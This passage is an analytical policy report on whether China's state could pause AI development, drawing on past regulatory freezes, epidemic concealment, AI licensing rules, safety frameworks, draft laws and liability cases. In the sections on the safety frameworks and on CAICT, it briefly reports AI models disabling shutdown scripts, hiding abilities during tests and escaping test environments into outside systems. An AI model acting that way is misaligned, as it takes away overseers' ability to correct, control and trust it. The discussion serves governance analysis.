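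| Ant share sale, 2020 | Political discipline, with some financial risk | Financial regulators and the exchange | 10 days after Ma's speech | Indefinite | No date or condition set |
| Game licences, 2021–22 | Social order | Games regulator | No single trigger | About 9 months | Firms complied; economic damage grew |
| Exam photo functions, 2025 | Social order | AI companies, without a published order | Planned in advance | Exam hours over four days | End of the exams |
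| New robotaxi licences, 2026 | Physical safety | Central agencies and cities | Within a month | About 3 months | Industry-wide safety review |

Fear of a rare and terrible accident motivated the nuclear freeze, and an AI pause would need the same motive. The robotaxi freeze took place in circumstances more relevant to AI, and it was much shorter. Bloomberg saw the return of permits as a sign that Beijing was again prioritizing competition with the United States. The two freezes are only roughly comparable, because a stalled taxi is far less frightening than a reactor meltdown and there was less to review.

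None of these halts stopped research. Studios could still develop games, and robotaxi companies kept most of their cars on the road. An AI halt of the same kind would block new public releases while laboratories continued to train more capable models. That would protect users from a faulty chatbot but would do little about loss of control, which could begin inside the laboratory. Chinese regulators may have the legal power to go further, but these cases include no example of them using it against a technology in which falling behind would be a military risk.

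### Zhang's cycle of laxity and crackdown

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains many of these sudden reversals in *High Wire* (2024), a book about China's crackdown on its technology companies between 2020 and 2022. She told Tech Policy Press that her "dynamic pyramid" model describes Chinese regulation as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. A few top leaders set priorities but depend on officials far below them for information. While the leaders want an industry to grow, regulators have little reason to restrain it, even when the law lets them, so problems accumulate. Once the leaders notice and show displeasure, agencies that had held back compete to look tough. They often go too far, investors panic, and the leaders call for restraint, after which the cycle starts again.

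Over Christmas 2023, China's games regulator proposed new curbs on players' spending, and investors in the big games companies suffered heavy losses. Within days the regulator had approved 105 new games and declared full support for the industry, as Kurtenbach (2023) reported. Reuters later reported that the authorities had removed Feng Shixin, the propaganda official in charge of publishing, who had announced the end of the 2018 freeze on game approvals. Other regulators could conclude that being too strict can also harm their careers.

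These cycles leave the ruler with wide discretion. Laws can stay broad and strict on paper while officials decide how hard to enforce them, so the leadership can tighten or relax controls without passing new laws. Companies cannot tell from the text of a law when officials will start to enforce it. An analyst told Reuters in 2022 that every games company was "scared of falling out of compliance", and some small ones were thinking of leaving the Chinese market. When the 2026 freeze ended, the robotaxi company WeRide welcomed "predictable" regulation, even though there had been two unexplained freezes in less than two years. Companies this nervous are easy to direct and may obey before anyone gives an order.

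*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues that China's AI rules offer the public little protection and mainly serve to encourage the industry. According to the University of Cologne's summary, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, she warns that by the time top leaders learn the full extent of the harm, it may be too late to reverse it. In Zhang's cycle, correction comes after visible damage. That is tolerable with games or consumer loans, but after a loss of control over AI, correction might no longer be possible.

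The policy cycle the Carnegie Endowment describes implies that an American lead in AI would keep Chinese regulation loose. On Zhang's account, a shock could tighten it at any time, provided the news reached China's top leaders. Fukushima supports her on this point. They saw the disaster on television and did not have to wait for their own officials to report it.

### SARS and the top-secret report

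SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang recounts in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004) that experts sent the province's health bureau a report marked "top secret" in late January, but for nearly three days no official authorized to open it was available. Under the rules of the time, an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry announced it.

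Guangdong gave its first press conference on SARS on 11 February 2003, after rumours had reached the World Health Organization (WHO) by email. Ten days later a doctor from the province checked in to a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS eventually killed 774 people worldwide. In early April China's health minister insisted that Beijing had only twelve cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to broadcasters that a single hospital had sixty, and *Time* magazine published his account. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's case count from 37 to 339. It then quarantined thousands of people and had the outbreak under control by late June.

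China tried to fix the problem in 2004 by introducing an online system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to the national disease control centre, bypassing local politicians. That spring, the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory, causing nine infections and one death. The health ministry announced the cases, and the government admitted the accident while the world was still paying attention to SARS. The head of the disease control centre later resigned.

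The WHO's members also rewrote its rules in 2005. The revised International Health Regulations require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency, and then to keep sending accurate and timely information. They let the WHO act on reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them. This is a better design than the nuclear notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, because it does not depend entirely on the government that had the accident.

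### COVID-19 and the duty to notify

China's new online system failed in December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan were seeing patients with an unexplained pneumonia. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a public notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and from an international disease-monitoring service. It asked Beijing for details the next day and received them on 3 January.

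It is arguable whether China had broken the 24-hour rule by then, because the 24 hours start only once the government has assessed the event. Its later conduct is harder to defend. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a Shanghai scientist let an Australian colleague publish it. Police in Wuhan had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. The city then announced no new cases for more than a week, while local and provincial legislators held their annual meetings.

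The central government shares the blame with local officials. On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a private teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press. The public did not learn until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Three days later the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that he could release information only with permission from higher authorities.

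China's secrecy has continued to hinder the search for the virus's origins. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group said that most of the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information the group had requested.

Local officials' incentives explain much of the concealment. Suppose an official faces a career penalty of 1 for raising a false alarm and 5 for being caught hiding a real disaster (the numbers are invented). If the official thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an outbreak is serious, the expected penalty is 0.5 for silence and 0.9 for reporting, so the official keeps quiet. Raising the penalty for concealment to 20, as Beijing may have hoped to do by firing people after SARS, makes reporting the better choice. But if the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the penalty would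 have to be about 1,000. Punishing concealment afterwards is therefore a poor way to get people to report early signs of a rare catastrophe, as an AI laboratory would need to do, and ending the penalty for false alarms would work better.

### The gas that foreign stations detected

CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end its production by 2010. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA reported that global emissions had been rising since about 2012, and that the extra gas probably came from East Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then spoke to foam makers in China, and eighteen companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

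*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. The team took measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes brings air from China, and used weather models to trace where the gas had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

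China sent inspectors to foam factories and closed illegal producers. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) that the region's annual CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, to 5,000, by 2019. Outside detection and domestic enforcement apparently combined to reduce emissions, and no foreign inspector entered a factory.

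However, some of the fall in CFC-11 production may have come before the first foreign report in May 2018, by which time Chinese environmental inspections had already become stricter for other reasons. Park and colleagues also tracked two other gases associated with making CFC-11. These declined a year or two earlier than CFC-11 itself, so production probably fell during 2017 and 2018.

It was also an easy case for Beijing. The offenders were mostly small private businesses that local officials had failed to police, and there is no good evidence that the central government approved of them. Stopping them did the state little harm and repaired its reputation. If the foreign stations had traced the gas to a military programme, Beijing would have had much more reason to deny it, as Moscow did with its anthrax.

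An AI training run releases nothing that a monitoring station in South Korea could measure, so other countries would depend on insiders to learn that a model had begun to resist its operators. Any Chinese engineer thinking of speaking up would know that police reprimanded Li Wenliang for warning fellow doctors about the coronavirus outbreak in Wuhan.

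## What Chinese AI rules allow the state to stop

The Chinese state can test a model itself, without waiting for an engineer to raise a concern. It requires developers to submit chatbots for review before releasing them to the public, and it can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Whether this amounts to a power to pause a model depends on how early in its development the state may intervene and what the reviewers look for.

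### Getting a chatbot approved

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. They cover companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, in practice nearly every general chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and register with the CAC.

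Preparation starts with the training data. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, developers should sample each source before using it and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Staff should then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole dataset, of which at least 96% have to be acceptable.

Next the developer tests the model's answers with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks is political, such as inciting people to subvert state power. The rest concern discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and inaccuracy in fields such as medicine. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer,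 so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse all discussion of China.

The developer sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests and forwards the application to Beijing. Approval is officially called "filing" but works like a licence, and by the CAC's count 302 services had approval at the end of 2024. A company whose product runs on an approved model needs only a simpler local registration. Under older rules on algorithms, the provider must also file a description of its algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. The national standard is officially only a recommendation, but regulators judge applications by it, so developers have little choice but to follow it.

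After launch, a provider that finds illegal content has to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm. Regulators impose penalties under other laws where those apply. Otherwise, they can issue a warning, order corrections, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. An April 2023 draft would also have let them end a service permanently. Since January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst failures to deal with banned content, and regulators can also close the app.

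The 90% pass mark lets a model launch after failing 100 questions in 1,000. This makes sense for a test of content, because one bad answer does little harm and the company can add a filter later. A pass mark means much less for loss of control, since one failure might be catastrophic and a capable model might behave well only because it recognises the test. The standard builds on a February 2024 technical document with instructions for developers to be careful with AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for any of this. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that the authorities still concentrate on politically sensitive content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

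The CAC could use the same review for other purposes. The 2023 measures set no deadline for its decision, so it can hold a model back without formally suspending anything. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests that Beijing would not need a new review process to delay a model with dangerous hacking skills.

### What the review does not cover

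The 2023 measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it for its own research without asking the CAC. No Chinese rule requires developers to get permission to train a model above a set amount of compute, though most treaty proposals centre on such a threshold. If the danger comes from AI that improves itself, this gap is serious, because a laboratory would probably use such a system internally long before selling it.

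Since April 2026, one rule has applied earlier in development. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes ethics-review measures from the industry ministry and nine other institutions. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects. This formally creates a check before training, but the first review comes from the developer's own committee or a service it hires, and a committee of employees is unlikely to stop a project on which the company's future depends. The standards for assessing risk have also not been written yet.

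Open weights are another gap. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Suspending the developer's own chatbot doesn't affect those copies. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, write that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread, according to AI Safety in China. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they want a permanent assessment centre before any jump in capability. They would set the tightest distribution limits for the most dangerous models, which could do serious harm if misused.

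The government seems to be moving that way, though safety is only one of its reasons. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and the developer Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect basic models to stay freely available, frontier capabilities to face a security review, and the most sensitive models to remain inside China. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

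An export control of this kind would give the state clear legal authority to keep a model's weights from foreigners. It would not make the developer stop improving the model at home. A rival government would also have trouble telling whether Beijing was acting out of caution or to keep an advantage.

### How catastrophic risk entered the texts

Chinese officials have written about loss of control over AI since 2024, mostly in non-binding documents. The main series is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project, says the framework aims to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. It also acknowledges that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete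 with humans for control.

Version 2.0, released a year later, added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival. The second version also advised developers on practical measures, including kill switches and the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

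TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction may escape human prediction and control. A boxed passage describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The framework calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic risks. It also names innovation and development as the top priority, and lists American export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

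| Text | What it adds on catastrophic risk | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI might one day seek power and compete with humans | No |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence; the principle of preventing loss of control | No |
| TC260 emergency-response guidelines, September 2025 | Procedures for AI incidents, with a brief mention of frontier risks | No |
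| Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force January 2026 | General support for AI risk monitoring and assessment | Yes, but the AI clause puts no new duties on companies |
| Ethics-review measures, April 2026 | Review of AI projects before they begin | Yes |
| Guidelines on AI agents from the CAC and other agencies, May 2026 | Developers should be able to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour, including "operational loss of control" | Official guidance, weaker than a regulation |
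| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Resistance to shutdown, deception in tests, recursive self-improvement | No |

Non-binding texts still matter in China because regulators borrow from them. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told state television, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a benchmark for assessing companies. The Carnegie Endowment thought version 2.0 could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. However, the warning about self-copying AI has been in the series for more than two years and has not led to a test that developers must pass.

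Officials admit some of the weaknesses. Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical centre, said after the release of version 3.0 that China still lacked routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Another official described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Such a system could include a real test for loss of control if somebody wrote one. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who told members at the first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. Its priorities for the year include agents and guardrails but no standard specifically on loss of control.

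### A medium-to-low priority

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry ministry think tank that runs many of the state's AI tests, explained in a November 2025 safety report why loss of control gets less attention. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, CAICT ranks each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind it. Severe risks already visible in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots get medium priority because they are common but less serious. Loss of control over a self-aware AGI gets "medium-low" priority because CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near future.

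This ranking is reasonable for a ministry dividing a budget among problems, but much less suitable for a danger that might appear suddenly. Such a danger would become a priority only once the technology had matured, and tests and laws take years to write. CAICT partly accepts this, since it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking also predates most of the incidents included in Framework 3.0. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the controls of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials cannot treat this as an American problem. CAICT had already added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half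 of the year covered only some of these risks, and the first published results concerned AI agents on phones and other devices.

### Zhou Hui's safety valve

The clearest Chinese proposal for a pause power comes from Zhou Hui, a deputy director of the cyber law office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution. In a journal essay in late 2025, Zhou described China's AI rules as a patchwork of broad principles, rules for single industries and low-level regulations, with weak enforcement and unclear authority. Zhou rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later, and called for a comprehensive law that would cover the whole life of a system, from design and training to retirement. The law should promote development, prevent harm and keep AI from improperly expanding the power of companies or public bodies.

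Zhou also cited leading scientists who fear that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. Once the comprehensive law is in place, Zhou wants a further legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. It would have strict triggering criteria to prevent abuse.

The proposal covers development as well as release, so it would close the largest gap in the current rules. It also gives the decision to the cabinet, which froze reactor approvals within days of the Fukushima accident. As *AI Safety in China* reports it, the essay gives no compute threshold or list of dangerous capabilities that would trigger a suspension, and it assigns nobody outside the government to check that a suspension has happened. Foreign inspectors could not rely on the proposal without a separate agreement.

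China's rulers may wonder what they would gain from such a law, since the State Council can already stop almost anything it wants to. The main novelty is the strict criteria, which would limit when the government may act. Those limits would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a ruler's interest in predictability does not extend to stable rules that limit the government. A foreign government would want a law that requires the State Council to act when a laboratory crosses a line, because only then could Washington predict what Beijing will do. If the law merely permits the State Council to act, the decision stays with the leadership.

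### Rival drafts of an AI law

Zhou's safety valve depends on a comprehensive law that does not exist. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, and groups of scholars began writing their own versions, including the CASS group that Zhou leads. Scholars associated with the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) published another draft in 2024, and a group at Nanjing University released a third in April 2026.

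| Draft | Form | Treatment of extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| CASS Model Law, with changes for version 4.0 outlined in spring 2026 | Detailed law of about 30 pages | Developers of foundation models and agents would have to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures |
| CUPL scholars' draft | Detailed law of about 30 pages | A later article by the group calls for frontier safety standards, early warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks |
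| Nanjing AI Basic Law | Thirteen pages of principles, with details left to later rules | High-risk activities include some that could trigger systemic risk by spreading widely or across borders |

The CASS and CUPL groups share several members and seem to be converging. Their texts would impose duties on developers before a disaster happens, and early versions of the CASS law went further, requiring a government permit to develop any AI on a "negative list" of risky kinds. The Nanjing draft is less useful on loss of control, but its limits on the state are more striking. It would prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance, though the effect of that ban would depend on who decides what is unlawful.

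Plans for a national AI law have changed direction more than once. After 2023 the legislature's plans became vaguer, though Zhang Linghan, who led the writing of one draft, argued that the state had not given up and was working AI into many existing laws. AI Safety in China gives the road traffic law as one of Zhang's examples. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a single AI law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe". By July the government intended to speed up legislation, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). On 4 November, the day after the national planning agency's press conference on the new five-year plan, Caixin reported that China would accelerate a "basic, comprehensive" AI law but still had no national law devoted to AI. "Basic" may mean a law closer to the short Nanjing model, which would leave any suspension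 power to later rules.

### What developers do without being told

Two Chinese developers have recently accepted limits that no published rule seems to have required. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, comparing it with Anthropic's Mythos 5 for cyber defence, but held back the weights because hackers might use them. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for such a delay. Z.ai had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

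The weights were public by 22 October, about two months later. The delay gave defenders time to repair software, and by Z.ai's count its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. But the screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's computers, so a downloaded copy has only the trained refusals as safeguards, and a skilled user can train those away. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that Chinese laboratories were tuning open models to be better at cyber tasks while some American ones slowed their releases.

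Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in October that Moonshot has also taken steps to curb the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Users who download a model can remove some limits more easily than others. If a developer leaves material on cyberattacks out of the training data, the limit is harder to undo than if the model is only trained to refuse, because a user has to teach the model the missing material.

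These may be the exceptions. SecurityLab, a Russian cybersecurity site, reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026) that only nine of 857 model releases came with a public risk assessment before launch. At the Shanghai conference, Asia Society's researchers found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules, not as research worth doing for its own sake. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while those against loss of control stagnated, though in October it noted a new safety department at ByteDance.

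If laboratories do little more than the rules require, the content of the rules matters a great deal. Companies that trained their models to avoid thousands of political questions would probably also pass a test for dangerous capabilities if their licences depended on it.

### Who would enforce a halt

A law that covered training would still need people to enforce it. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, shows how much such a law might require. The plan begins with a twenty-year moratorium on superintelligence. It would ban AI that improves other AI or can escape its environment, and require licences for models above a certain size. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute staff and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

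China has no regulators of that kind. In 2003 it set up an electricity regulator that was supposed to be independent of the industry, but merged it into the energy administration ten years later. The CAC answers to the Party leadership. Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China described enforcement by the CAC and the science ministry as "selective and uneven", carried out in campaigns that followed the priorities of the moment. If the leadership wanted a model finished, a regulator would find it hard to insist on a halt. It might at first overlook an underreported training run and eventually hide the whole project. American regulators also face political pressure, but they can go to court, and the press or a company's rivals can expose any favour the company receives.

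Local governments are a separate difficulty because they carry out much of the daily enforcement, but their leaders advance by producing growth and investment. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by underreporting emissions and disabling monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Foreign scientists later traced most of the new CFC-11 to these two provinces. An AI company can be as valuable to a province as a steelworks. Anhui has iFlytek, for example, and Guizhou has built much of its recent economy on data centres. A provincial office that depends on such a company for prestige and taxes has good reason to warn it before an inspection.

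The laboratories might also evade the rules on their own. A laboratory could train several models that each stay below a compute limit and then combine them, or buy chips on the grey market. It could also get more out of a small model by giving it more compute when it answers, which a limit on training compute would not cover. Internal controls may not help much. In 2023 security researchers found that the shopping app Pinduoduo exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competing apps, and nobody inside the company had stopped it. Western companies evade rules too, but their investors and customers can more easily sue them.

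The most practical response to these problems is to ask for competence and openness to inspection rather than independence. China's civil nuclear industry is the model. Its safety regulator sits inside the environment ministry and its atomic energy authority under the industry ministry, so neither is independent of the Party, but both have technical staff and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring central inspection teams that bypass provincial governments, with foreign experts present. The treaty could describe the foreigners' role as training and technical support, which would spare Beijing the embarrassment of a clause saying its local officials can't be trusted. Many technology companies also have Party committees, which could report breaches if the leadership wanted to know about them.

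The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for international safeguards and keeps its military sites off limits. Inspectors look for missing nuclear material, while China's own regulator remains responsible for safety. A comparable AI agreement would let foreign inspectors into only the data centres that Beijing had selected. It would help most if the leadership was sincere and needed protection from its own provinces and companies, but it would do little against a secret project that the leadership had ordered.

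China's reasons to comply may also weaken over time. According to Cheung and Wang, leading Chinese founders estimate that their country is about two years behind the United States because it has less computing power. Access to foreign chips is therefore valuable to China. Suppose Beijing would gain 3 units from secretly breaking a halt, but would lose 5 if it were caught and cut off from foreign chips and markets (the numbers are invented). Cheating would then benefit Beijing on average only if the chance of exposure were below 60%. If Chinese factories learn to make good enough chips and the loss falls to 2, cheating would benefit Beijing even if exposure were certain.

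The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it has fewer sales left to threaten to cut off. It could instead offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, and the offer would be safer with chips that transmit data on their use. But the offer becomes less valuable as Chinese chips improve, so an agreement that relies on it would be easier to reach now than in a few years.

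## Who pays for harm: AI liability without independent courts

A regulator who answers to the Party may never order a favoured laboratory to stop. Liability is supposed to work without an order, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has its own reason to prevent it.

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%. The measure prevents $15 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. A developer that would have to pay for the whole accident will take it, and one that would pay nothing probably won't. No official has to know the measure exists, which is an advantage with AI because developers understand their models better than regulators do.

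For this to work, victims must be able to sue, judges must be willing to rule against a company the government favours, and the company must have enough money to pay. In the example, the measure is worth its cost only if the developer expects to pay at least two-thirds of the damage on average. The developer will therefore skip it if half of all valid claims fail in court, or if the whole company is worth only $500 million, because it cannot lose more than that. The economist Steven Shavell called this lack of money the judgment-proof problem.

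Liability works poorly for catastrophic harm in every country. An accident that cost $10 trillion would bankrupt any AI company, and one that killed most people would leave hardly anyone to bring a lawsuit. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages after a smaller accident if the developer had risked a much larger one. Developers would then pay for the risk while they still exist, but a judge would have to impose an enormous sum for a disaster that did not happen. A judge who depends on a government that wants the company to succeed is even less likely to do so than an independent one.

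The legal standard also affects whether a laboratory has reason to delay training a dangerous model. Under fault liability, a company pays for harm only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. A laboratory that takes every customary precaution during training will probably owe nothing under a fault rule. That rule therefore encourages it to train carefully but not to delay, whereas strict liability gives it some reason to delay.

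### Ultraman and an imaginary campus

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, contains both standards. Fault is the default, but producers are strictly liable for defective products, and strict rules also cover nuclear plants, explosives, dangerous germs and some other hazards. The code has no special rule for AI. In *China AI Note*, a guide to the law as of February 2026, Duan describes a dispute among Chinese lawyers over whether to treat a defective AI system as a defective product. Even the strict rule for products excuses a producer if no one could have detected the defect with the science of the time. A developer might use that defence if its model had hidden its abilities during tests.

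The first Chinese ruling on a company's liability for AI-generated content came after a company with Chinese rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued a website that generated pictures of him. On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that the website had infringed copyright and had failed to take the reasonable care that the 2023 generative AI measures require, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*. The site had no complaints system, did not warn users of the risks and did not clearly label its pictures, as Mondaq's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable of Copyright Infringement* explains.

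The plaintiff asked for 300,000 yuan and the court awarded 10,000 (about $1,400), according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* quotes the court's reasoning that the industry was young and courts should not burden providers excessively. In a separate Ultraman case, a Hangzhou court held a platform liable because it let users share small models that drew the character, and a higher court agreed, according to Hogan Lovells. The lower court ordered the platform to delete those models and pay 30,000 yuan, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Chinese judges can therefore order a company to withdraw a model, at least in a copyright case.

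The next important case began in June 2025, when a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot described a campus that the university did not have and repeated the claim when Liang objected. It also generated an offer of 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. After Liang entered the university's admissions information, the chatbot generated an admission of the mistake and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

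Liang lost in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company because an AI is not a legal person. It also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, and so applied the fault rule. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, lists the court's four reasons. A chatbot has no specific purpose against which to check its quality, the information it produces is not usually highly dangerous, its provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates, and strict liability might hold back the industry. Liang had also not proved any loss. Neither side appealed.

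Under the reasoning about control, the case for strict liability gets weaker the less a developer can foresee or control its system. This is awkward for anyone worried about runaway AI, because a lack of control is what would make the system dangerous.

The court's standard of care also does little for safety. Providers have to warn users about errors and take the technical precautions usual in the industry, so a laboratory gains nothing in court by being safer than its competitors. The court counted the model's completed government filing as evidence of care, so a laboratory could defend itself with an approval that involved no test for loss of control. The duty is much stricter for content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told 浙江法治报 that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates such content. Courts and the internet regulator thus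 both put the most pressure on developers over prohibited content.

In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court confirmed fault-based liability as the default in guidance to all lower courts. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes. Self-driving cars and other physical AI products remain subject to strict liability for defects. But generative AI providers only have to take more care, even in high-risk fields such as medicine and finance, as legal scholar Sun Haoliang explains in Legal Daily. A rogue model that attacked computer networks would probably also count as a service rather than a product.

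Under the same guidance, a provider whose AI defames someone is liable if it does not act promptly after the victim complains. This rule makes sense for defamation, because the provider can still stop the false statement from spreading. The rule would be useless against a catastrophe that left no time for a complaint.

Other parts of the guidance favour victims. If a company withholds data without good reason, judges may presume that the other side is right. China Youth Daily reports that developers who deny copying someone's work must produce evidence about their training data, and Yicai reports that courts can require carmakers to hand over driving records. These rules would matter after an AI accident, because the best evidence would be in the laboratory's own logs. People's Court Daily also reports that the Supreme People's Court's judicial committee wanted to curb developers' drive for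 profit, and mentions another case in which a provider was liable after its AI invented a criminal charge.

Only a statute could replace the fault rule, so the scholars' drafts of a national AI law matter. Ng (2024) reports in *AI Policy in China* that the two earlier drafts, from the CASS and CUPL groups, set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. Legislators could apply strict liability to the same systems. Both drafts also include exemptions for open-source AI. According to *AI Safety in China*, the Nanjing draft sets different duties for developers, providers, deployers and users, and grants rights to people affected by AI.

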